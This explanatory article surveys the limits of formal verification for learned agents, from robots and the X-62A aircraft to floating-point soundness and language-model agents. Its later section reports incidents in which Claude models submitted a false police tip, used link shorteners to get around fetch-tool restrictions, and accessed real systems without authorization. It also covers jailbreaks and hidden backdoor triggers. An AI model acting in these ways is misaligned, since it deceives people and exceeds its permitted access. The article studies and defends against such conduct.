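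More runs would narrow this gap, but the theorem also requires a bound that holds from the worst entry state, whereas a success rate over random entry states is an average. If a sub-policy always failed from one entry state in fifty and always succeeded from the rest, its average would be 0.98 and its worst case would be 0. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, particularly in a version with infinitely many entry states, where a ball rolls through the labyrinth.

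Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, prove the probability for each part instead. They train each sub-policy with its own certificate V, which is similar to the docking certificates but suited to random disturbances. V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least some number λ in every unsafe state. Each step lowers V on average until the robot reaches the target or an unsafe state. Because the average starts at 1 or less and keeps falling, V is unlikely to get large, and the chance that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. With λ = 50, the robot reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.98.

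Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound than this, which matters when the bounds for many parts are multiplied together. However, their method requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances, whereas Neary and colleagues need only a simulator. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method in a single environment with nine rooms, so they have not yet demonstrated the reuse across layouts seen in the labyrinths. The simulated LiDAR car that could drive any track made from five kinds of segment comes closer to combining proof with reuse across layouts.

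### Environments that choose, and other agents

An unknown layout stays the same during a run, but pedestrians and other vehicles can do something different at every step. With three possible layouts, a deterministic robot has three possible runs from a given start. If the environment can instead respond in any of three ways at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible runs.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, study a neural policy in an environment that may respond to the same action in several ways. The responses have no probabilities, so a safety proof must cover every possible sequence of them. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state, even if the environment has only one possible response. The same is true of hybrid systems. If the number of steps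 is fixed, the problem is decidable, but it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

Their tool checks the branches in parallel and stops as soon as one contains a violation. This works well for finding faults that appear within a few steps, but proving safety still requires checking every branch. They tested it on a variant of VerticalCAS. The method allows only a finite number of responses at each step, while a real pilot could climb at any rate within a range.

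Having several learning agents makes the problem larger still. One robot on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 possible positions, but five robots have 10 billion joint positions. With three actions each, they also have 243 joint actions per step. Marzari and colleagues list this exponential growth among the main open problems in the field. Agents that coordinate often need to remember what they have seen, so a verifier must also work out which memories can arise.

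Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent in a cooperative team separately, since the checks can run in parallel, but they leave open when this is enough to make the whole team safe. Separate checks could miss a collision between two robots that meet head-on in a corridor, if one steps to its left and the other to its right. Either move would be a safe way around a stationary obstacle, but because the robots face each other, both end up on the same side of the corridor.

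Few results cover several learned policies acting together. The aircraft proofs involved a second aircraft, but it flew straight and did not react. Amir and colleagues left moving objects and multiple agents to future work.

### Who chooses the family

In all of these studies, the researchers decided which layouts to include, and some of their choices are easy to miss. The Turtlebot's sensors are 30 degrees apart, so at a distance of 18.5 centimetres, neighbouring rays are almost 10 centimetres apart. A table leg could stand between them without affecting any reading. The leg would be less than 5 centimetres from the centre line of the robot's path, and the robot is about 18 centimetres wide, so a policy could pass every collision check and still drive the robot into the leg.

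A developer also has an incentive to choose a small family of layouts, because that makes the proof easier. In the made-up drone example, lowering the maximum building height from 45 metres to 30 makes a failed proof succeed, even though the drone is the same. The solver cannot determine which height is right for a particular city, so someone who knows where the drone will fly has to check the bounds. That may be a regulator or an operator who had no part in the proof.

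The proof guarantees nothing about layouts outside the family. A proof for up to five obstacles does not cover six, even if the sixth is far from the robot's path. The policy may still work there, and Galesloot and colleagues found that policies trained against the worst layouts also did better than others in unseen layouts. But this evidence is experimental, and there is reason to be cautious about neural policies. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that learned robot policies are well known for performing poorly in situations unlike their training.

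An operator can sometimes check before a mission starts whether it falls within the family. A drone operator, for example, can look up no-fly zones and altitude limits. This check is harder for a robot that discovers its surroundings as it goes. The Turtlebot can sense only one metre ahead, so its policy cannot count the obstacles in a building or detect that a layout has one more than the family allows.

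## Running a verified network on a real machine

Even in a layout its proof covers, a robot can behave differently from what was proved, because the verifier analysed a mathematical function and the robot runs a program. To deploy the trained network, engineers save it to a file, connect it to sensors, often compress it, compile it for a particular chip and surround it with other software. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mismatch between what was verified and what the machine runs a "semantic gap".

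### Saving the network to a file

Developers usually train a network in a library such as PyTorch and then convert it to ONNX, a standard file format that verifiers can read. They often convert it by running the network once on a sample input and recording the operations. George and colleagues warn that such a recording can miss parts of the program that did not run on that input.

Suppose a car's policy includes a rule that halves the steering angle below 1 metre per second. If the developer makes the recording at 5 metres per second, the file will lack the rule. At low speed, the policy that the verifier analyses will then steer twice as sharply as the one in the car.

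Some networks also work differently during training. For example, a network may switch off random neurons while it learns, so a developer who saves it in the wrong mode gets a different function. George and colleagues list this among the ordinary bugs of machine learning, along with mismatched array shapes and data preparation mistakes. These bugs are dangerous for verification because the file still loads, the network gives plausible outputs and the verifier returns a proof.

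### Feet, metres and scaled inputs

Networks learn best when all their inputs are similar in size, so developers scale the raw measurements first. For example, a made-up aircraft network might receive distances in feet, subtract 20,000 and divide by 60,000. A property about distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet then becomes a property about scaled inputs from −0.308 to −0.303.

Now suppose the aircraft's software supplies the distance in metres. The same distances arrive as 457 to 549, which scale to values between −0.326 and −0.324. None of these values is in the range the verifier checked, so the proof covers none of the situations it was meant for.

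Scaling multiplies an input by a constant and then adds another, which a neuron can also do before its activation function. A developer can therefore make the scaling the first layer of the network and state the property in feet, so that the verifier checks the scaling too. This catches a wrong constant, but it can't show that the sensor reports feet.

Many reinforcement learning programs keep adjusting how they scale inputs during training, using running averages of the inputs seen so far. They often store these averages separately from the weights. Anyone who loads the final weights with an older set of averages is running a policy that nobody has trained or verified.

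### Compression

Engineers often shrink a network by storing each weight with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, which are about 0.0078 apart when spread evenly from −1 to 1, so rounding changes a weight by up to about 0.0039. In a neuron with 50 inputs between −1 and 1, rounding the weights can change the weighted sum by up to about 0.2.

Compressing a network can easily change which action gets the highest score, so a proof about the original network does not carry over to the compressed one. The simplest solution is to compress the network first and then verify the compressed version. A team that verifies first may have to verify again after compression.

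### The order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for neural networks, holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

With exact arithmetic, both answers would be 1. Neither the developer nor the verifier necessarily knows which order the machine will use. Compilers may rearrange additions to save time, and graphics processors add many numbers in parallel. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain that the order can depend on the hardware, the memory size, the software library and even how many inputs the network processes at once. On some machines it varies from one run to the next.

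The order of addition can change which action a policy chooses even when the numbers are less extreme. Suppose a policy gives "right" a score of 1,000.0001, while the score for "left" is the sum of 1,000 and ten contributions of 0.00002 each. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding a single contribution to 1,000 leaves it unchanged.

| Order of additions | Score for left | Score for right | Action |
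|---|---|---|---|
| Add the contributions to 1,000 one at a time | 1,000.0000 | 1,000.0001 | right |
| Add the contributions together, then add 1,000 | 1,000.0002 | 1,000.0001 | left |

Exact arithmetic also gives "left", so a proof that the policy turns left here would be correct for the ideal network but wrong for a machine that uses the first order of addition.

Most decisions have a wider margin than this. When n numbers are added in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 51 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, that limit is 0.0003. If a verifier shows that the best action leads by more than 0.0006, the order of additions in the last layer cannot change the choice. A full analysis also has to include errors from earlier layers.

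Besides rounding, overflow can cause numerical errors. A policy that acts at random usually turns its scores into probabilities by computing e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸, so a score of 89 overflows and the division may not produce a number. Subtracting the highest score from every score first avoids this and leaves the exact probabilities unchanged. A proof that uses real numbers applies equally to both formulas, even though the first can fail on the machine. George and colleagues use a closely related calculation as one of their examples of bugs that verification can miss.

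### Two kinds of soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its conclusions hold for the ideal network, computed with exact real numbers. It is practically sound if its conclusions hold for every output the deployed network can produce, given its machine's precision, rounding and order of additions.

Most verifiers aim only at the first. Many handle rounding carefully, but they do so to keep their own calculation from losing the exact answer. In the example with 10⁸, range arithmetic that adds in the second order returns the range from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0. A verifier with perfect arithmetic would have the same problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

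Szász and colleagues proved that range arithmetic and its more precise relatives, including zonotopes, are not practically sound in general. They also made every verifier they tested give a wrong result.

Practical soundness takes more computation because a verifier may have to allow for every order in which the machine could add. There are three ways to add three numbers and about 34 million ways to add ten. A typical neuron in the ACAS Xu networks adds 50 weighted inputs and a bias, which can be done in about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest possible result. The verification problem is NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is too.

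Verification takes much less computation if the engineers can make the machine always use the same known order of operations, precision and rounding. Range arithmetic that follows the same steps is then practically sound, with no search over orders. A general error bound like the one above also avoids the search, but it widens every range and so leaves more queries undecided. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the search too, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order as long as the total fits in memory. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, suggested compressed networks that use it for this reason.

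Jia and Rinard compared five ways of computing the same type of layer in PyTorch, on CPUs and GPUs. The rounding errors usually differed, and the networks, when run, violated guarantees given by a verifier that assumed exact arithmetic.

How much this matters depends on the agent and on who supplied it. For a pendulum controller with a continuous output, rounding changes the torque only slightly, usually by far less than the disturbances that a careful closed-loop proof already allows for. The risk is greater when a policy chooses between a few actions and the proof holds by only a small margin. It is greatest when an operator uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone they don't trust, a case that Jia and Rinard raise.

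### One definition for training and proof

TorchLean tries to close the gap by defining the network once, inside the proof language Lean. The same definition can run with exact real numbers, ranges of numbers, or 32-bit numbers that follow the floating-point standard bit by bit. A theorem about the network therefore has to state which arithmetic it assumes. Other tools can suggest bounds, but Lean checks them before they count as proved.

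George and colleagues proved that this framework's method of calculating gradients, which training relies on, is correct for every network built from supported operations. They also proved that, for basic arithmetic, their bit-by-bit model gives the same result as calculating exactly and then rounding, provided nothing overflows.

The results for particular networks are much smaller in scale than those of the leading verifiers:

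| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits, with a single layer | 318 of 360 images proved robust to small changes |
| Small networks for handwritten digits, in the style of VNN-COMP | 6 of 30 queries proved, in 14 to 23 seconds altogether |
| The same 30 queries with an outside tool, α-CROWN | 13 found safe, but not yet proofs in Lean |

The 30 queries also ran on Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, whose behavior can't be proved within Lean's logic, so the six proofs still depend on trusting that arithmetic.

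Explicit rounding is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller and a Lyapunov function, a short training stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can use a graphics processor instead, but the proof doesn't cover the code that runs there. George and colleagues state as an assumption that this code matches the definition, including the order in which it adds numbers. TorchLean's main contribution so far is to make such assumptions visible, which is useful, but any guarantee about a large policy running on a graphics processor still depends on several of them.

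### Delays between sensor and motor

Closed-loop proofs often assume that the policy receives the current state and that its action takes effect immediately. On a real machine, reading the sensor, running the network and moving the motor all take time.

The small pendulum policy worked through earlier, which acts every 0.1 seconds, shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone holds the rod still, 0.1 radians from upright, and lets go. With the same step-by-step formula for the motion, the result depends on how old the policy's readings are:

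| Age of readings | Motion of the rod |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | returns to upright |
| 0.1 seconds | swings about 0.04 radians past upright, then settles |
| 0.2 seconds | swings ever more widely, and passes the safe limit of 0.2 radians after 1.7 seconds |

When its readings are old, the policy keeps pushing after the rod has started to move back. The network is the same in all three rows, so a check on single decisions would give the same result for each.

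A verifier can model a two-step delay by extending the state with the two commands that haven't reached the motor yet. The pendulum's state then has four numbers instead of two, so a grid over it needs as many cells as a grid for the cart-pole. If the delay varies, the verifier has to account for that too.

### The X-62A and its flight controls

The X-62A, or VISTA, is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test new control software. Learned agents have flown it in the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

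An agent on this aircraft moves the control surfaces only indirectly, through other software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) connected a runtime filter through a Lockheed Martin module called SACS, which sends the aircraft's state to the control program and passes the program's commands to the flight controls. Their program commanded a roll rate and a load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity, or g). SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of software worked out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A closed-loop proof about an agent would need an accurate model of all these layers as well as of the air.

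According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, the teams first tried their agents in software simulations, then in simulations with the flight hardware, and then in the air. The observations, actions, task and training method were fixed in advance. One team got a new type of neural network flying within six months. But the flights left out real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents, which are some of the hardest parts of an environment to model.

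*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned flight test of a neural network controller with a runtime filter, on either the X-62A or a Learjet. The other precautions would include a safety pilot on board and test limits that leave the pilot enough room to recover the aircraft if the system crosses them. The team would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand, and a human would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range. The analysis covers only what a demonstration flight needs, which is less than an operational aircraft would need.

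*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also tested a filter in simulation, with an agent that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The filter had to keep the aircraft from colliding or leaving its permitted area. The filter's proof relied on a simple model of how an aircraft moves, but the simulator used a much more detailed one, based on flight data and including time delays. The simulator also stopped the run if the aircraft broke any of a long list of other limits. The filter still worked, which is encouraging evidence about the simple model, but the proof does not extend to the detailed one.

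### A limit that the aircraft overshot

Singletary and colleagues tested their own filter on the real aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a learned agent. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the filter gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a safe manoeuvre, such as a level turn. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

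Another test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. In the model, the aircraft's load factor N follows the command u with a short lag:

rate of change of N = (u − N)/τ

Here τ is a fixed time that sets how quickly the aircraft responds. In the model, N cannot rise above 4 as long as the filter keeps the command u from exceeding 4. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the filter capped the command correctly, but the measured load factor still went over the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g.

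Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. But the lag in their equation can only slow the response, not make it overshoot, so the real aircraft must respond in some way the model leaves out. The model treats the aircraft as a single point, assumes it always flies exactly where its nose points, and ignores wind.

They count all 14 tests as successes, which is fair because the excess was small and a designer could prevent it by capping the command a little lower. Strictly speaking, though, the aircraft broke a limit that it should have kept according to the mathematics. The filter's theorem holds for any pilot, human or learned, but only in the model of the aircraft. The flight tests provide evidence about the real aircraft, but only in the 14 situations they covered.

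### Aviation's safety rules

Civil aviation relies on established safety processes. The NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) gives the example of ARP 4761, a guideline for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. It explains that safety-critical systems also depend on conservative designs, predictable surroundings and trained people who take over when something unexpected happens. An agent that replaces the pilot has to handle unexpected events itself.

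van Wesel and Goodloe recommend writing down every assumption, because breaking one can invalidate the whole analysis. Some assumptions concern the surroundings, and others the machine itself, such as how accurate its sensors are and how often its parts fail. A spare sensor may justify assuming that the readings are reliable, but even that has limits, since weight, space and money restrict how many spares an aircraft can carry.

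A bad sensor reading affects one output in ordinary software, but it can affect every later decision of an agent that trains on it. Reinforcement learning agents may also keep learning while they operate. A proof about a network covers only one set of weights, so it no longer applies after the first update. To keep a guarantee, an operator has to freeze the weights, verify each new version, or rely on a filter whose proof does not depend on the network.

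### Software proofs written by AI

Most of the code around an agent is conventional software, which has become much easier to verify formally. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs written by its AI model Claude for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes instead of a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, each of which exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume models of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

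They also total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

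The proofs are about compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

This kind of work could remove several of the risks around a learned agent. The code that reads sensor messages, scales the inputs, runs the filter and sends commands to the motors is ordinary software, and a crash in any of it could be as dangerous as a bad decision by the network. But code that treats metres as feet can run without crashing, so ruling out that kind of error requires someone to specify what the code should do. OpenNET reports that Claude has also done this sort of proof, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, matches the published standard. The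 formula in a braking filter could serve as a standard in the same way.

No such standard exists for the world outside the computer. People designed the RISC-V processor to match an exact description, but gusts of wind, shiny hallways and other drivers have to be modelled from measurement and judgement, and a proof checker cannot check whether the model is right. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, observe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. For example, a proof that the docking filter's code is correct would not have prevented the collision at half thrust.

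## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. With tools such as a web browser or a payment system, it can act as an agent that books flights, writes programs and fills in forms. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program or another model that scores each attempt at a task.

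### Text as state, tokens as actions

The state is the text so far, including the instructions, the user's messages, and the output of the model and its tools. An action is a token, which is a word or part of one. A tool call is a string of tokens in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out. The environment is whatever the tools can access.

While a language model is only generating text, the model of its environment is exact, because the next state is the old text plus one token. Tool calls make the environment hard to model. If the agent requests a web page, the next state contains whatever comes back, and nobody can write a useful rule for what a web page may contain.

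The states are discrete, but there are far too many for a verifier to list in practice. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ states in Go. Agents often work with much longer texts.

Most language models also choose their tokens at random, with probabilities computed by softmax. Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so in exact arithmetic every token has some chance of being next. A model that samples from all of these tokens can therefore produce any text, and no claim that it will never write a particular sentence is true. Such a claim can be true only if developers exclude unlikely tokens or always select the most likely one. Otherwise, the best possible result is an upper bound on the probability of unwanted output, like Bacci and Parker's bound for the pendulum. Even a bound of one in a million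 per reply would allow an average of ten bad replies a day from a service that sends ten million.

### Attention and softmax

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which also use softmax inside the network, in a step called attention. At each position in the text, the network scores every position it can look back at. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network takes a weighted average of the numbers stored at those positions.

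Marzari and colleagues point out that attention and softmax violate the piecewise-linear assumptions behind many verifiers. A verifier can split a ReLU network into a finite number of linear cases, but it can't do this for softmax. Attention scores are also products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and most verifiers could not handle products of this kind in Pensieve.

Range arithmetic can overestimate how much the output of attention varies. Suppose two positions both store the value 1, so their weighted average is always 1. If each score can lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Range arithmetic ignores that the weights add up to 1, so it returns a range from 0.54 to 1.46 for the average. A large model has dozens of attention layers, and the calculation for each layer starts from the overly wide range produced by the one before.

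Newer verifiers are designed to reduce this excess. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLU functions to tighten its approximation, while *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimizes over softmax exactly. An exact answer can be computed for a single weighted average with known values because raising a position's score always pulls the average towards that position's value. The average is highest when every position whose value is above some cut-off has its highest possible score and the rest have their lowest. With n positions, a verifier has to try at most n + 1 cut-offs, instead of 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

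Varying text length is a separate problem, because a proof about texts of 20 tokens doesn't cover a text of 21. Marzari and colleagues note that transformers reason over histories of varying length, and describe verification for them as an open direction.

### Small classifiers and large agents

Most proofs about transformers concern robustness, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the output. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) verified networks with up to 12 layers that classify sentences as positive or negative. Some of its proofs cover every way of replacing words with synonyms. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions.

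These classifiers are tiny compared with language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 VNN-COMP competition. A classifier also makes only one decision per input, whereas an agent that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 decisions, each depending on the earlier ones.

Nobody appears to have published a proof about the behaviour of a language model as large as those used as agents. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes verification of these models as still mainly probing and testing. It proposes a link to weighted automata, an older kind of model that reads a text symbol by symbol, moves between states, and combines the numbers attached to its moves into a weight for the whole text, such as a probability. The paper also gives a statistical test of whether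 two such automata produce the same distribution of texts, within a tolerance. A test like this might eventually help to show that a compressed model still behaves like the original, but it would not show that either model is safe.

### No formula for harm

Even a verifier that could handle a model of any size would need a property to check. For aircraft, the property was a distance of 500 feet. For a chatbot, people want something like "it never gives harmful advice", an example that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses.

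Whether an answer is harmful depends on facts outside its text. The same dose of a medicine may be right for an adult and dangerous for a small child, so no condition on the words alone can separate good answers from bad ones. A formal specification would need a detailed model of the world, including the reader. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the AI never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They also note that people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

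*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a similar point about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context. The developer also cannot know whether a chatbot's reply will end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, and so cannot tell whose mind to include in the model of the world.

A developer could instead use a rule that can be stated formally, such as a ban on certain phrases, but a model can give the same advice in other words.

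### A police form among the random web pages

Rules about actions are easier to state than rules about harm, but the people writing them have to anticipate what the agent will encounter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which they did not. In one, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But according to a line quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions".

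One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, and submitted the form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Even a prior proof that the agent would obey every prohibition on the list might not have ruled out this submission, because the list did not define "destructive" and it is unclear whether a false tip qualifies. The environment also extended well beyond a set of practice pages, since one of them led to a police department.

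Anthropic also reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A shortener gives a page a second address, so a rule about addresses could be formally correct and still let through a page it was meant to block.

In an earlier group of cases, the assumption about the environment was false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Any proof that assumed a closed network would not have applied to those tests.

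### Rules on tool calls

Many business rules are much more precise than "do no harm", and ordinary software can enforce them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes systems where the policy exists only as a document that the model is supposed to follow, while the tools accept any correctly formatted call. If the model cancels a booking that the policy protects, the cancellation goes through without an error.

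The remedy is a gate between the agent and its tools. Like the docking spacecraft's runtime filter, it works without any proof about the network. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything.

The gate's rules are short logical formulas, so a solver can check them before anyone uses them. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules and the solver searches for cases that expose a gap or a conflict with fixed security requirements. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. An administrator also reviews them, and the system deploys a rule set only when every query returns UNSAT.

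Suppose an airline's agent may refund a refundable ticket up to its price, and may also pay any customer up to $50 as a goodwill refund. The requirement is that no refund exceeds the ticket price. The solver would find a violation, such as a $45 goodwill refund on a $30 ticket. If the airline caps goodwill refunds at the ticket price, the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that the rules meet the requirement for every ticket price and refund amount.

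The agent could still refund the same $30 ticket twice, since each call passes the check on its own. To prevent this, the gate has to record how much the agent has already refunded, and the requirement has to cover the total. This is again the difference between a single-decision check and a closed-loop check, but here the state is a few database entries.

The facts the gate checks must also be reliable. *NOMOS* (2026) takes them only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims, so an agent can't unlock a payment by writing that the customer has confirmed it. The gate allows or blocks each call within microseconds, without consulting a language model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also tracks which messages and tool results influenced a call, so a rule can stop private data from reaching an outside address through several tools or agents.

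Translating the written policy into formulas is probably the weakest step. Doing it by hand is laborious, so *NOMOS* and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automate it. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical tasks, the second system's rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. But a solver can only compare formulas with other formulas. If the translation leaves out an exception for children travelling alone, and no formal requirement mentions them, every query can still return UNSAT.

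The gate's guarantee covers only the tool call. It can ensure that an email goes only to known customers, but not that the email is truthful. A ban on submitting forms would have stopped the false police tip, but a gate that allowed forms could not have checked whether the tip was true.

A proof checker can establish that a program meets its specification regardless of who wrote it, as with Claude's proofs for open-source libraries. But a proof about code that an agent wrote doesn't establish what the agent will do on its next task.

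### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not only about its software. They propose that a "guaranteed safe" system should have the usual parts of formal verification on a larger scale: a world model (an environment model that covers the system's effects on its surroundings), a safety specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

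They argue that testing cannot provide this. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a network so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

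They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model must therefore be very accurate for the guarantee to remain strong over many steps. With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee is 95 per cent after 50 steps and only 37 per cent after 1,000.

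A proof has to cover every plan the system might try, using a model that people can inspect, while an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works. This seems to undercut another reply, which is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well.

Their last reply is the strongest. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The racing car example supports this, because its engineers could identify reflections as missing from the model, although they did so only after the crashes.

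Some supporters hope to avoid verifying the network at all. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that extracted the addition method a small network had learned, rewrote it in Python, and proved the code correct for all numbers. Tian and colleagues similarly replaced a controller with linear rules. The talk calls the addition network a toy example, and nobody has done a comparable extraction for a whole language model.

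### The case against

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has an equally strong proof about any machine operating in the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the verification covered only internal bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent.

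He also doubts that anyone could measure the world well enough to start the calculation. To predict how a new virus affects people, a model would need detailed data about a human body, and a years-long Google project mapped only a millionth of one brain. His most practical objection is that a user who receives a proof about an internet chatbot cannot check that the proof describes the system that is answering.

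One critic of Dickson's post replied that he attacks a stronger claim than the one being made. Proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless would require simulating whole human bodies, but the proposals include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This criticism is fair, and the narrower goal is closer to the tool rules, which also restrict named actions. However, it gives up protection against pathogens that are not on the list.

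Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof with little computation. Another commenter replied that this works for proving that a program does what it should, but not for proving that "it harms nothing else". A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and no specification could list all such bugs in advance.

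Omohundro then explained that he aims to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, a more modest goal than proving that an AI behaves well. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, an opponent also welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

### What changed by 2026

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and this has happened. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, but he expected modelling and specification to remain difficult. He thought decisive help with those would come only from AI well beyond human experts, if at all.

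So far, research on agents fits his expectation. The 2026 tool rules depend on records such as prices, recipients and confirmations, which already have a formal model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A hand-written limit on refunds is at level 3.
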